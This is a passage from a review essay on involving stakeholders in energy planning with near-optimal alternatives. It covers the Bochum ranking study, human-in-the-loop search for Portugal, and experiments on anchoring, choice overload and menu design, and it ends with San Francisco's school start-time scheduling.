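Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop to discuss these differences. The rankings would help set the agenda, since participants could take the geothermal plant and the data centre as common ground and focus on heat pumps and biomass. They would still need to look at complete plans, because even if everyone's acceptable ranges for each technology overlap, there may be no plan that falls inside all the overlaps.

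### How far the ranking can stand in for a choice

The method does not require people to read all 691 energy plans, which are too many for anyone to read. Nor does an analyst have to shorten the list by guesswork, as happened with the five plans in the earlier study. The method also avoids two of the problems in Longyearbyen, because it has no starting design to pull people's choices towards it and nobody has to handle several sliders and metrics at once.

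The drawback is that the stakeholders never choose a plan. They answer questions about attributes, and their top-ranked plan is a prediction of what they would choose. A simple check would be to show each person that plan, the cheapest plan and one from the middle of their ranking, without labels, and ask which they prefer. If most people picked the plan the formula had ranked first, its ranking of the other 688 would be much easier to trust.

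The prediction can go wrong when someone declines to answer. One stakeholder would not give weights to the environmental attributes, saying that long professional experience made it hard to answer in general terms. The analysis still describes this person as giving the environment a relatively low weight and places them in a small group with another stakeholder who did the same. But someone may decline because the question is too crude and still care very much about the environment. In a group of eleven, one such case can affect whether any plan satisfies everyone.

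The exponent is another weak point. Bergup and colleagues started with the same value, 0.2, for every stakeholder, although they derived it only roughly from the interviews. They say that stakeholders "largely" rejected full compensation, so some may have accepted it. They tested how sensitive the results are to this choice, and they recommend thorough sensitivity analysis whenever limited interview time forces similar simplifications.

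The exponent also makes the scores depend on how bad the worst plan in the set is. Two plans in the table tie under a weighted average, one scoring 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5. If the search adds a plan that puts the worst value on the second attribute twice as far from the best as before, their scores on that attribute rise from 0.1 to 0.55 and from 0.5 to 0.75, though the plans themselves have not changed. A careful stakeholder would account for the wider range by giving that attribute twice the weight of the other, and under a weighted average the two plans would still tie. With an exponent of 0.2, their overall scores go from 0.34 and 0.50 to 0.65 and 0.66, so adding a bad plan that nobody would choose removes almost the whole penalty for being uneven.

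Some of the Bochum plans included idle equipment, because a search that maximises installed capacity within a generous budget adds boilers whether or not the campus needs their heat. Bergup and colleagues found that idle equipment led to very high investment costs and staff requirements, and they left these plans out of their chart for those two attributes. But they calculated the ranges for the interviews across all 691 plans. Removing idle equipment before the second round would have given people more realistic ranges. A generous cost limit probably made the residents' designs more expensive in Longyearbyen, and in Bochum it could distort the weights.

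Bergup and colleagues note that MCDA methods normally deal with a handful of options, so they looked for patterns among the top-ranked plans instead of recommending one. That seems right, because the inputs were too imprecise for small differences between highly ranked plans to mean much. They assumed an error of about 10% in most of the attribute values, and the scores for regulatory burden, technical burden and campus area came from expert ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

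Eleven people are also too few to represent the campus, since only two represented its 37,600 students and two represented all the employees. The study is better evidence of which trade-offs divide people than of how many people are on each side.

### What the university has done since

While the earlier study was still in review, Esser wrote that the university would use the study's findings to guide how it elicited preferences internally, then commission detailed feasibility studies and put the results into practice. The interviews by Bergup and colleagues resemble the first step, but there is little public sign of the others. In its *University Development Plan 2026* (2026), Ruhr University Bochum promises more sustainable buildings and a smaller carbon footprint but does not discuss where the campus will get its heat. This omission is only weak evidence that the university has ignored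 the research, because the plan is a short brochure about general strategy and came out a month before the paper by Bergup and colleagues.

The university is working on both kinds of heat that all eleven stakeholders' top plans relied on. Its web page *renewable energy* describes geothermal heat from a Fraunhofer institute's research facilities, which was due to enter the campus network in 2023. It also describes a project to identify sources of waste heat by 2026. However, the partnership with the institute began in 2022, before either study appeared, so neither study led to it.

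The campus is still far from zero emissions. *Bescheinigung* (Klima, 2025), a certificate for the campus heat network, lists emissions of 171 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, based on planning data for 2027. At the campus's 2019 heat consumption, that would be almost 19,000 tonnes a year.

The 691 plans also lacked a real-world option, heat from the regional network. Stadtwerke Bochum's *Fernwärmeprojekt* describes a 3.5-kilometre pipeline, costing about €12 million, that would connect the campus area to this network. The municipal utility expects the pipeline to carry heat from efficient plants that also generate electricity, and in the long run renewable heat from other sources. Bergup and colleagues did not model heat from outside. They also had to leave out two ideas from the interviews, heat from a nearby wastewater plant and a thermal store, because they had no cost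 data.

One advantage of the method over sliders and lists is that the researchers could add the missing options, rerun the search and score the new plans with the answers they already have. They would need to ask the stakeholders again only if the new plans fell outside the ranges in the original questions, or if someone had changed their mind.

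## Portugal: a simulated test of searching again from preferred designs

Lombardi and Pfenninger tested a method they call human-in-the-loop MGA on a model of Portugal. The method searches again from designs that people like, whereas the Bochum researchers guided their search with values that people had described in interviews.

The researchers assumed five preferences, which they considered plausible after interviews in Portugal, and had a computer pick designs to match. The study can show whether a second search follows a preference. No stakeholders made choices in the test, so it can't show what people in Portugal would choose or whether they would like the results.

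### How favourites become a new search

The model designs a carbon-neutral energy system for 2050 that covers electricity, heat, transport and industry, and it can place wind and solar power in 18 regions. The first search produced 260 designs with a slack of 10%. For 80 of them, the search looked only for designs that differed from earlier ones in the technologies used and their location. For the other 180, it also pushed one of nine quantities, such as offshore wind or battery capacity, towards its maximum or minimum.

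In practice, people would look through these designs on a website and mark their favourites without having to explain their choices. Analysts would then take the five most popular. The test instead used five assumed preferences: low energy imports, onshore wind spread across regions, little new infrastructure, little reliance on large projects that need central planning, and little hydrogen. For each preference, the computer picked one design at random from the 26 that satisfied it best.

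The next step, decoding, identifies what makes each favourite unusual by comparing its capacity in each main technology with the average across all 260 designs. A technology at least 15% above average counts as wanted, and one at least 15% below counts as unwanted. Suppose the average design has 20 gigawatts (GW) of onshore wind, 8 GW of offshore wind and 30 GW of solar, and a favourite has 14, 12 and 34 GW. Onshore wind is 30% below average and offshore wind is 50% above, so the program will look for designs with less onshore and more offshore wind. Solar is only 13% above average, so it doesn't affect the search.

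The second search then solves:

minimise a·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + b·L − c·M, subject to c·x ≤ (1 + ε) C* and the model's other constraints

In the objective, each x is the capacity of one technology in one region, and its weight w rises if earlier designs relied heavily on that technology there. The first term steers the search away from designs it has already found. L is the total capacity of the unwanted technologies, and M is that of the wanted ones. In the objective, a, b and c set how much each term counts. In the cost limit, c still stands for unit costs.

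Lombardi and Pfenninger ran this search once for each of the five favourites, and a sixth time with all the decoded features that did not contradict each other. Each search produced 45 designs, for a total of 270.

Decoding turned the preference against concentrated wind farms into less onshore wind and more offshore wind, as in the example. This is a reasonable guess, but the preference was about where turbines stand, and the decoded features were national totals. A country can build less onshore wind and still put all of it in two regions. Lombardi and Pfenninger point out that the same method could use regional features instead.

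Decoding also keeps the direction of a preference but loses the amount. If b and c are both 1 and the first term is left out, the favourite in the example scores 14 − 12 = 2. A design with 5 GW of onshore wind and 20 GW of offshore wind scores −15. Lower scores are better, so this design wins, even though it is far more extreme than the one the person liked. A preference for somewhat more offshore wind is treated as a preference for as much as possible. The researchers suggest grading how strongly people want each feature. That would improve the balance between features, but the score would still improve with every extra gigawatt of offshore wind.

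### What the second search found

To look for compromises, Lombardi and Pfenninger scored every design on the five preferences and added the scores with equal weights. The best-scoring design was in the second set. About 1% of the first set (roughly 3 designs) and 18% of the second (roughly 49) scored within 25% of it.

The results for the separate preferences were less even:

| Assumed preference | Share of matching designs in the second set |
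|---|---|
| Little hydrogen | Much higher |
| Little reliance on centrally planned projects | Much higher |
| Low energy imports | Higher |
| Onshore wind spread across regions | Slightly higher |
| Little new infrastructure | Lower |

The last result follows from how the search works. Pushing a wanted technology upwards means building more of it, so repeated pushes tend to produce designs with a lot of equipment. The researchers suggest weakening the push by reducing b and c relative to a.

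Lombardi and Pfenninger also tried a stricter threshold of 10%. In the example, solar would now also count as wanted. With more features to push at once, the search pushed each one less, and more designs had little new infrastructure, though still slightly fewer than in the first set. But the share with little reliance on central planning fell, because the extra features weakened the push towards technologies such as rooftop solar. No threshold is obviously correct, and they recommend calibrating it in a simulation before involving real people.

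A search can succeed for a reason other than the one decoded, as it did for the wind preference. From the designs near the best compromise in each set, the researchers picked the one with the least concentrated wind farms. In the first set's design, two regions had most of the onshore wind. The second set's design spread it much more evenly, with about the same total of 20 GW. The improvement therefore came from moving turbines, although the decoded instruction was to build fewer. The most likely cause is the first term of the objective, which discourages building in the same places again.

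### Why the test is partly circular

The test used the same five assumed preferences to choose the favourites that guided the search and to score the result. One of the six searches aimed at all the compatible features together and produced a large share of the designs near the best compromise. A search for designs that meet several goals should find more of them than a search that ignores those goals.

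The test was still worth doing because the method could have failed, and it did fail for new infrastructure. The program had no direct access to the preferences and had to work from five designs, each picked at random from 26. The gain is also too large to come from the extra computing alone. If the first search had continued to 530 designs at the same rate, it would have found about five near the best compromise, whereas the two sets together contain about 52.

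Real people would be less helpful than the simulated ones, who each had one clear preference and always picked a design from the top tenth. Someone who looks at a dozen designs out of 260 may want several things at once and miss the designs that suit them best. Researchers could test the effect of poorer choices without recruiting anyone, by picking the favourites from the top half instead and checking how much of the gain remains. They could also guide the search with four preferences and score the designs on the fifth, so that the designs aren't scored on a preference that guided the search.

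The score is also a plain weighted average, a method the Bochum stakeholders largely rejected, so some of the 49 designs may be unacceptable to at least one stakeholder. Lombardi and Pfenninger write that more middle-ground options make agreement possible but do not guarantee it.

SEEDS, the research project behind the study, had some evidence about real preferences. de Tomás Pascual, Soleymani-Fard and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of uncertainty associated with each scenario across multiple dimensions*, describe three rounds of questionnaires with ten experts, a workshop with 19 people, and an exercise in which 55 people compared criteria in pairs. *Narratives expectations and policy criteria* also draws on a survey of 500 citizens. In the final round of questionnaires, the experts reached consensus on every question about new technologies and decarbonisation, but on only half of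 those about public acceptance. Weights from the 55 people's comparisons would have been a better basis for the compromise score than equal weights, at least where their criteria matched the five preferences.

### What a narrower menu leaves out

The second set has more designs near the favourites and fewer elsewhere. For example, the first set covers the range of hydrogen production fairly evenly, while most designs in the second are at the low end. Lombardi and Pfenninger acknowledge that the second set appears less diverse overall and regard this as the intended effect.

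The narrowing also affected consequences that were not among the five preferences. In *Socio-environmental metabolic pattern and associated impacts of energy system scenarios*, de Tomás Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) compared a first set of 260 designs for Portugal with a second set of 270 on five environmental indicators, including land and water use. The second set tended to have fewer extreme values in either direction, and only the indicator for depletion of metal ores improved significantly. A resident who raised water use at a later meeting might therefore have fewer low-water designs to choose from. De Tomás Pascual and colleagues attribute the second set to "a participatory process", but these are probably the same 270 designs that were based on simulated favourites. The later paper by Lombardi and Pfenninger is more credible on this point because it explains how the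 computer picked each favourite.

A hasty first choice could persist this way. Suppose a resident wants low energy imports and quickly marks a design that achieves them with offshore wind. The second menu then consists mostly of designs with a lot of offshore wind, so the resident picks one of those. The second choice seems to confirm the first, even though the menu may no longer have included a design with low imports and plenty of solar. Further rounds could correct the mistake, as long as each menu still included a design with less offshore wind and more solar. A simpler safeguard is to keep the first 260 designs available alongside the new ones.

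The first set of alternatives matters even if people choose carefully from it. In *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for electricity grids, where operators can relieve overloaded lines by switching some lines off or rearranging substations. They generated 100 configurations for each of two test networks, used formulas in place of an operator to pick the best ten, and generated 100 more. The typical result improved on several measures, but the new configurations were rarely much better than the best of the first set, and many were duplicates. One formula rewarded staying close to the grid's normal configuration, and neither the first search nor the second found anything good by that measure.

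Bannmüller and colleagues also found that giving more weight to exploration and less to the feedback produced more distinct configurations and slightly better top results, while the typical result stayed about the same.

They replaced the 15% threshold with weights that depend on how far the average favourite differs from the average design. This removed an arbitrary setting and performed as well or better. But with real groups, averaging the favourites could hide disagreement. If half the participants want much more offshore wind than average and half want much less, their preferences cancel out and the search gives no weight to the technology they care about most. Running a separate search for each favourite, as in the Portugal study, avoids this.

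A person can't realistically rank 100 configurations, so Bannmüller and colleagues also ran the test with a menu of ten and three favourites. The typical result was slightly worse, and the best configurations from the larger test did not appear, but the second search still found useful options.

### Refining a menu during a meeting

A second search requires many runs of the full model, so participants may have to wait for another meeting to see the new designs. Interpolation, which creates new designs by mixing existing ones, is much faster. Lau and colleagues tested it on a model of New England's electricity system, in which one full run takes about ten minutes. Starting from 200 designs, they produced 50 new ones in 0.03 seconds. They then added a limit on gas power and took 2.17 seconds on a laptop to generate 200 designs that met it. Running the full model 200 times, one run after another,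 would take about 33 hours.

A group can tighten the budget in the same way. If a design costs 10% more than the cheapest one, a mix of 60% of that design and 40% of the cheapest costs at most 6% more than the cheapest. Lau and colleagues did this for all 200 designs in 0.35 seconds. They imagine an environmental group asking how little farmland a plan could use and a climate group asking for less gas, after which the two combine their requests to see what remains possible.

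The amounts of equipment in a mixed design are exact, but the program only estimates how the system would operate. In the New England test, it overestimated total cost by about 3% on average and by up to 7%. A design shown as 8% above the optimum might be only 5% above it, and a group with a firm limit of 6% would reject it by mistake. Estimates of emissions were usually within 10% but could be wrong in either direction, so a small difference between two designs may just be estimation error. Lau and colleagues recommend fixing the equipment and running the full model for any design that people are seriously considering.

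Interpolation also can't go beyond the designs already found. If a participant asks for less gas than any of them contains, the inner and outer boundaries that Hajikazemi and Steinke compute would help. A request inside the inner boundary is possible and one outside the outer boundary is not, so only requests between the two need a full run of the model. Their new method takes at most seven seconds to choose each point to test, while an earlier version took more than eight hours by the 94th round. Each test still requires a full model run, so the boundaries have to be computed before the meeting.

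Mixing would not work for the grid configurations, because an operator can't leave a switch half open.

### The missing field trial

TU Delft (2021) had already presented the idea of training the search on stakeholders' needs, with Portugal as the example. The SEEDS project planned two rounds in which website users would choose designs, with a new search in between. *Stakeholder-based sustainable energy scenarios*, a page by the website's developer, describes a map on which users could vote for energy scenarios. But Lombardi and Pfenninger's 2025 paper lists a field experiment with real stakeholders as future work, and Bannmüller and colleagues simulated the feedback again later that year. Lau and colleagues propose live use but have not tried it with a group. Outside energy, officials in San Francisco have taken part in repeated searches for school schedules and zones.

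A field trial would need a comparison group to be convincing. Half the participants could receive a second menu based on their favourites, and the other half an equally large one from an ordinary search. Both groups would then choose from their new menu and the original designs, without knowing where each design came from. If the first group picked new designs more often than the second group did, the search based on favourites would have found something they wanted.

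## Experiments on how the form of a menu affects choice

Every resident in the Longyearbyen study used the same screen, so the study could not separate their preferences from the screen's influence. Researchers can do that only by giving similar groups different menus for the same decision. Very few have tried this with near-optimal plans, so most of the evidence comes from simpler energy tools, delivery routes, elections and consumer goods.

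### Different options against similar ones

The inventor of MGA helped run one of the earliest tests. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, had people work on an airline scheduling problem using computer-generated solutions. The researchers compared the effect of providing a few very different solutions with that of providing a set of similar ones, like those an analyst might get by slightly changing the model's inputs and solving it again. People and computer together performed better with the very different solutions.

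Suppose each airport that could serve as the airline's hub has a 30% chance of a serious drawback that the model misses. If three plans use the same hub, there is a 30% chance that all three are bad. If each uses a different hub and the drawbacks are unrelated, the chance is 2.7%.

This result supports offering a menu of varied options. A planner deciding whether to use MGA would also want to know whether such a menu works better than a single optimum that people can edit. Testing that requires a different comparison.

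### Guiding a computer's search

Around 2000, Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories developed a system that let people guide a computer as it planned delivery routes. In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) tested which parts of this work people do well. In each problem, a fleet of trucks had to reach 100 customers within time windows, using as few trucks and as little driving as possible.

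Participants started from a schedule that the computer had already improved. They marked each customer on a map as having high, medium or low mobility. The computer then tried moving only high-mobility customers, and only to routes with no low-mobility customers. Marking most customers as low-mobility therefore left the computer with a smaller problem, which it could search more thoroughly.

Three people, each with at least eight hours' experience of the system, guided searches on ten schedules. The researchers had picked the schedules so that two minutes of unguided search would improve exactly half of them. Guided searches succeeded in 19 out of 30 cases, compared with 15 for unguided search, and the four extra successes were all on schedules that the computer could not improve alone. All three people also achieved larger improvements than the unguided search for the first 30 to 40 seconds,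 but only one was still ahead after two minutes.

The same people were good at deciding when to stop a search. They stopped after a little under a minute on average and got 74–81% of the improvement available in two minutes, whereas always stopping at 60 seconds would have got 68%. They were worse at spotting individual customers worth moving. The three participants were right 9%, 16% and 19% of the time, compared with 11% for random picks.

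Two novices later tried about 40 schedules each. Their guided searches improved 68% of the schedules, compared with 56% for unguided searches. The two novices often improved different schedules, which is a reason to let several people guide separate searches.

The percentages are very rough because the experiment had only five participants. It also scored people on the number of trucks and the distance driven, which the computer was already minimizing. A faster computer could make the same gains without human help. To test what people can add to a model, researchers would have to score the schedules on something the model leaves out, such as which customers complain when their usual driver changes.

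### Sliders against four fixed scenarios

Building an interactive tool takes much more work than putting a few plans on a web page. Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019), in *Are interactive web-tools for environmental scenario visualization worth the effort?*, tested whether the extra work helps people understand the options. They randomly assigned 313 Swiss adults, none of whom worked or studied in the energy sector, to one of two websites about the country's electricity supply in 2035.

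One website had 13 sliders for ways of supplying or saving electricity, and showed how seven impacts, such as air pollution and cost, changed as the sliders moved. The other showed four fixed scenarios as screenshots of the slider tool with short descriptions, so both groups saw the same kind of information in the same graphic style. Participants then answered seven true-or-false questions with the website still available.

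| Average number of answers | Four scenarios | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.03 | 3.54 |
| Wrong | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| Don't know | 1.41 | 1.36 |

The difference of half a question is fairly small, about 0.27 standard deviations, but it looks larger after allowing for lucky guesses. Someone who guessed on as many questions as these participants answered would get about 2.8 right. The scenario group beat that by about 1.25 questions and the slider group by 0.7.

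The slider group had understood less, but both groups gave similar ratings for how well they understood the material, how much they trusted it and how engaging it was. Asking users whether a tool helped them is therefore a poor way to evaluate it. Vågerö and colleagues report that participants in Longyearbyen felt better informed, but a short quiz would have better shown whether they were.

Still, the test probably favoured the fixed scenarios. One statement in the quiz was that the impact on local air pollution is low in any scenario. A person with four scenarios could check this at a glance, while a person with sliders had to build scenarios to test it. Participants also did not have to choose a plan, the task sliders are meant to help with. Someone who wants a mix not among the four scenarios can find it only with the sliders.

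Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Xexakis and Trutnevyte describe two studies of medical risk graphics, one in which interactivity made no difference and another in which it reduced understanding. But in a study of household appliances, an interactive tool was better than educational slides at helping people find the appliance with the lowest lifetime cost. That task had a single clear goal, whereas matching 13 technologies with seven impacts is much harder, and people spent only five or six minutes on the website, about as long as the shortest sessions in Longyearbyen.

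For sessions that short, a few fixed plans seem the safer choice. If sliders are necessary, the display should have fewer of them and fewer metrics. Xexakis and Trutnevyte suggest showing people varied examples before they build their own scenario, though the examples can influence what people build.

### Whether informed choices last

Volken, Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2018), in *Perspectives of informed citizen panel on low-carbon electricity portfolios in Switzerland*, followed 46 people in Zurich who read factsheets, used a slider tool called Riskmeter and took part in group discussions. Their knowledge improved, but four weeks later they tended to return to their initial opinions. A choice made at the end of a workshop is a weak basis for a thirty-year plan if participants would choose differently a month later.

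*Informed Citizen Panels on the Swiss Electricity Mix 2035* (2019) repeated the procedure with 33 people in Geneva and got a different result. Participants read the factsheets for an average of 77 minutes and then attended a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. They rated their agreement with developing each technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Technology | Before | After information | Four weeks later |
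|---|---|---|---|
| Deep geothermal | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Woody biomass | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Waste incineration | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Most of the changes lasted, with woody biomass the main exception. Opinions of familiar technologies such as hydropower, solar and nuclear power hardly changed at any stage. Opinions of deep geothermal may have fallen partly because participants corrected a misunderstanding. Geneva has a well-known programme for heating buildings with shallower geothermal energy, and some participants had probably not realised the question was about a riskier, more expensive technology for generating electricity.

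The Geneva participants submitted a preferred electricity mix, discussed everyone's mixes in groups for 25 minutes and could then revise their own. The average mix did not change substantially. Individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and a group of 33 is too small to detect modest changes.

In *Informed minds, opinions aligned?*, Kunnas and Trutnevyte (2025) asked 78 people in six groups where Switzerland should put new solar panels, and measured their views three times over twelve weeks. After receiving information, people chose a more varied mix of locations, but some of these changes later reversed. Their general attitudes stayed fairly stable. *Affect or information* (2019) likewise found that a decision-support tool did not change how participants evaluated energy technologies, and warns that such tools might reinforce beliefs people already hold.

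None of the three panel studies had a control group that received no information, so news or repeated questioning could have caused some of the changes. The difference between Zurich and Geneva may also be due to chance, because the groups were small. But the results agree well enough to suggest that information mostly changes people's views of unfamiliar options, and that some of the change wears off.

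When someone goes back to their pre-workshop choice, it is unclear which answer a planner should use. The person may have forgotten what they learned, or may have decided on reflection that it mattered less than it seemed in the workshop. Giving them the factsheets again before asking a third time would help distinguish these explanations. If they then returned to their workshop choice, forgetting would be the likely explanation.

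### Where the sliders start

The best evidence of anchoring in energy planning comes from my2050, a public version of a British government calculator. Users design an energy system for 2050 with 14 levers, each with four levels of effort from 0 to 3. They can submit the design only if it cuts carbon emissions by 80% from the 1990 level.

Demski, Spence and Pidgeon (2017), in *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures*, gave three versions of the tool to broadly representative samples of the British public. In the ordinary version, used by 1,800 people, every lever started at 0. Another 204 people started from a high-technology future and 210 from a future of low-carbon living. Both of these starting designs already met the target, and the instructions asked people to explore and change them. Some of the levers started in very different positions:

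| Lever | High-technology start | Low-carbon living start |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 3 | 0 |
| Carbon capture and storage | 3 | 0 |
| Biofuels | 3 | 1 |
| Offshore wind | 0 | 3 |
| Home efficiency | 1 | 3 |
| Changes in how people travel | 1 | 3 |

The final designs differed on almost every lever, in the direction of the starting positions. People who started from the high-technology future kept more nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels, and did less to reduce demand. The effect was strongest for options people seemed unsure or ambivalent about. Support for offshore wind and other renewables depended less on the starting positions, since people included a lot of both even when the levers started at 0. Nobody was eager to shrink manufacturing, whatever the starting point.

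People who began with a ready-made future also spent less time on the task. Average times ranged from about 9 to 12.5 minutes, and the ordinary version took longest. All three groups were about equally happy with their designs, so measuring satisfaction would not have revealed the effect.

Researchers can express the strength of anchoring as a ratio:

anchoring = difference between the groups' average final choices ÷ difference between their starting positions

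In any study with two starting points, researchers can measure the effect of the starting point by dividing the gap between the two groups' final averages by the gap between their starting points. In an invented example, one group starts nuclear power at 3 and finishes at an average of 1.6, while another starts at 0 and finishes at 1.0, so the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2. A ratio of 0 means the starting point had no effect, and 1 means the groups stayed as far apart as they began.

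Psychological anchoring may not fully explain the my2050 results. People who started from a ready-made future could submit it almost at once, while those who started from zero had to find a way to meet the target, so some people may have stopped early. The levers also depend on each other, because a design that keeps a lot of nuclear power needs less offshore wind to meet the target. A starting point that strongly influenced a few levers could therefore have shifted many others.

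Ready-made futures work much like defaults, which are options that take effect unless people choose something else. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with almost 74,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small intervention. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily see a starting design from a government model in both of these ways.

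Starting from zero does not remove the problem, because zero is also a starting position. Starting from today's system makes it harder to separate what participants chose from what already existed. Riskmeter started this way, and the only existing plants it let users remove were nuclear ones. Hydropower made up about 44.5 of the 70 terawatt-hours in the average Geneva mix, but much of that was already there when participants began. The study also reported how much of the remaining potential participants chose to add, which was a little over half for large dams.

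It is better to randomly assign people different starting designs. Planners can then rely on the choices that stay the same across starting designs and treat the others as unsettled, which was not possible with the single starting design in Longyearbyen. Demski and colleagues similarly recommend using several contrasting scenarios.

### How many options to show

A longer menu is more likely to include a plan that suits a particular person. At Bochum, each stakeholder had a ranking of 691 energy plans. If an analyst picked n of them at random, a stakeholder's highest-ranked plan on the menu would have an average rank of 692 ÷ (n + 1), which is about 115th with five plans and 33rd with 20. Picking plans that differ from each other should do better than picking at random, but a short menu will still usually leave out someone's favourite.

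Critics of long menus argue that people cope badly with them, an effect known as choice overload. The best-known example is a grocery shop experiment in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). Of the shoppers who stopped at a tasting table, 3% went on to buy a jam when the table offered 24 kinds, compared with 30% when it offered six.

Later studies often failed to find a similar effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, although results varied a lot between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants and concluded that the effect occurs under certain conditions.

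The two findings can both be true. If large menus harm people by 0.4 standard deviations in half of the experiments and help them by 0.4 in the other half, the average effect is zero even though menu size matters in every experiment. The average also depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. Chernev and colleagues took the conditions of each experiment into account and found more overload when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to decide with little effort.

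Choosing an energy plan meets most of these conditions. The plans differ in many ways at once, few people have a settled view on heat storage, and someone stopped in the street may want to finish quickly. An energy manager with a week to study the plans is much better placed to compare them, so the right length for a menu depends on who is choosing.

No one has tested how far these results apply to public plans. Most of the experiments used consumer goods, which people choose for themselves and can often decline to buy. A town choosing a heating plan can't go without heat, and most of the people affected by the plan did not choose it. The experiments mainly measured whether people were satisfied, regretted their choice, switched to another option or put off choosing. A council could be less satisfied after looking at 20 plans instead of five and still make a better decision.

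One way to limit the risk is to show the options in stages. A group could look at five very different plans, choose one, and then see five variations on it along with the original five. The group would see ten plans in total, but only five new ones at a time. Researchers could test this against a single list of ten by asking people some weeks later which plan they still preferred.

### Order, early suggestions and dominated plans

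Elections provide good evidence about order because some places set the order of names on the ballot by lottery. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) studied California elections from 1978 to 2002. In nonpartisan races, where voters have no party label to guide them, candidates gained about three percentage points from being listed first. In general elections, order made little difference to major-party candidates.

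Residents looking at a list of energy plans also have no party labels to guide them, so the first plan may well gain an advantage. Near-optimal plans can have similar support, in which case a three-point advantage could change which one wins. Shuffling the list for each person takes almost no effort. In a meeting where everyone looks at the same screen, the organisers could use different orders for different groups.

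An early suggestion can have a stronger influence than a place on a list, because it affects how people think about the problem. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, tested three versions of a flight-planning tool with pilots and airline dispatchers. An early route proposal from the computer influenced how they assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. Such tools are brittle, meaning they can fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but this works less well if the computer's suggestion has already shaped that person's judgement.

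In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) tested AI support for diverting flights with 32 professional pilots. Some versions of the system recommended airports, and some pilots who used them treated the recommendations as the options to choose between. The simplest precaution for planners is to ask people what they want from a plan before showing them any, so that there is a record of each person's aims that the menu could not have influenced.

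Adding a plan that nobody wants can also affect the choice between the others. Suppose plan A costs 105 and uses 20 square kilometres of land, while plan B costs 108 and uses 12. An analyst adds plan C, which costs 107 and uses 22. A dominates C because it costs less and uses less land, but B does not dominate C because B costs more. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, an early report from marketing research, describes violations of regularity, the principle that a new option should never increase the share of people who choose an existing one. In this example, adding C would increase the share who choose A, because A is clearly better than C.

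The evidence is weaker for this effect than for defaults. It has appeared mostly when people compare options as rows of numbers, and later experiments with more realistic products often failed to reproduce it. But energy plans usually appear as rows of numbers, so the effect could occur with them.

Removing every dominated plan would be a mistake, because some people may want one for a reason the table leaves out. An analyst could instead show people the menu with and without C. If nobody chooses C but including it moves people from B to A, the analyst should drop it. If some people choose C, the analyst should keep it and ask them why.

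## San Francisco: officials choose school start times and zones

The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD), which has 133 schools and more than 50,000 students, used near-optimal alternatives to set the school start times that took effect in August 2021. In most experiments with menus of alternatives, by contrast, nobody carries out the plan that participants choose. SFUSD has also tried a related method for drawing the zones that determine which elementary schools a child can apply to, but it has not yet put any zones into use.

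### Why school buses make start times hard to set

A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. According to SFUSD (2021), gaps of 50 minutes allow one bus to bring students to three schools. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. The district needs 30 buses if they all start at 8:40, but may need only ten if they start at 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. If the third school is on the far side of the city, though, the buses can't get there in time, and that school needs ten of its own. The cost of one school's start time depends on the other schools' start times and on where the students live. With three possible times for each school, 133 schools have 3^133 possible schedules, or about 3 × 10^63.

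A 2019 California law prompted the San Francisco Unified School District to revisit its start times. The law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 a.m. and high schools before 8:30, and gave districts until July 2022 to comply. The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business reports that the district's chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue in December 2020. Delarue had already worked on school start times in Boston.

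Lian's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, an early abstract for a talk on the project, calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Officials know what a good schedule needs but can't compute one, while the researchers who can compute schedules don't know what a good one needs.

### From thousands of schedules to one

The finished paper, by Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025), begins with a simple model of how officials and researchers work together. Its main conclusion is that the two groups should depend on each other as little as possible. For example, officials might think of a new requirement, wait a week for a schedule that meets it, and take another week to find the next problem. At that pace, the four months between December 2020 and the April 2021 decision would allow about eight rounds. A faster algorithm would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from people waiting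 for each other. If officials can test requirements themselves, they can get through eight rounds in an afternoon.

The researchers therefore replaced detailed bus routing with a simpler estimate of transport costs, which let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They then generated a few thousand varied schedules with acceptable bus costs and put them in a Google spreadsheet. Officials could tick boxes to add constraints and see the best schedules that met them. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could also compare the effects on transport costs, community preferences and existing routines.

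The rough cost estimate was mainly meant to rule out very expensive schedules, and it was good enough for that. It would be less reliable for choosing between two schedules with nearly the same cost, but officials had other reasons for preferring one schedule to another. The final schedule gave many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time so that their teachers could train together. People can add an objective like this while they look at alternatives.

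District officials made the choice. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) also lists parents and principals among the tools' users, but UVA Darden and the 2025 paper's abstract mention only policymakers. This discrepancy matters when comparing San Francisco with Boston, because if only officials used the tools, the tools can't have made families feel involved.

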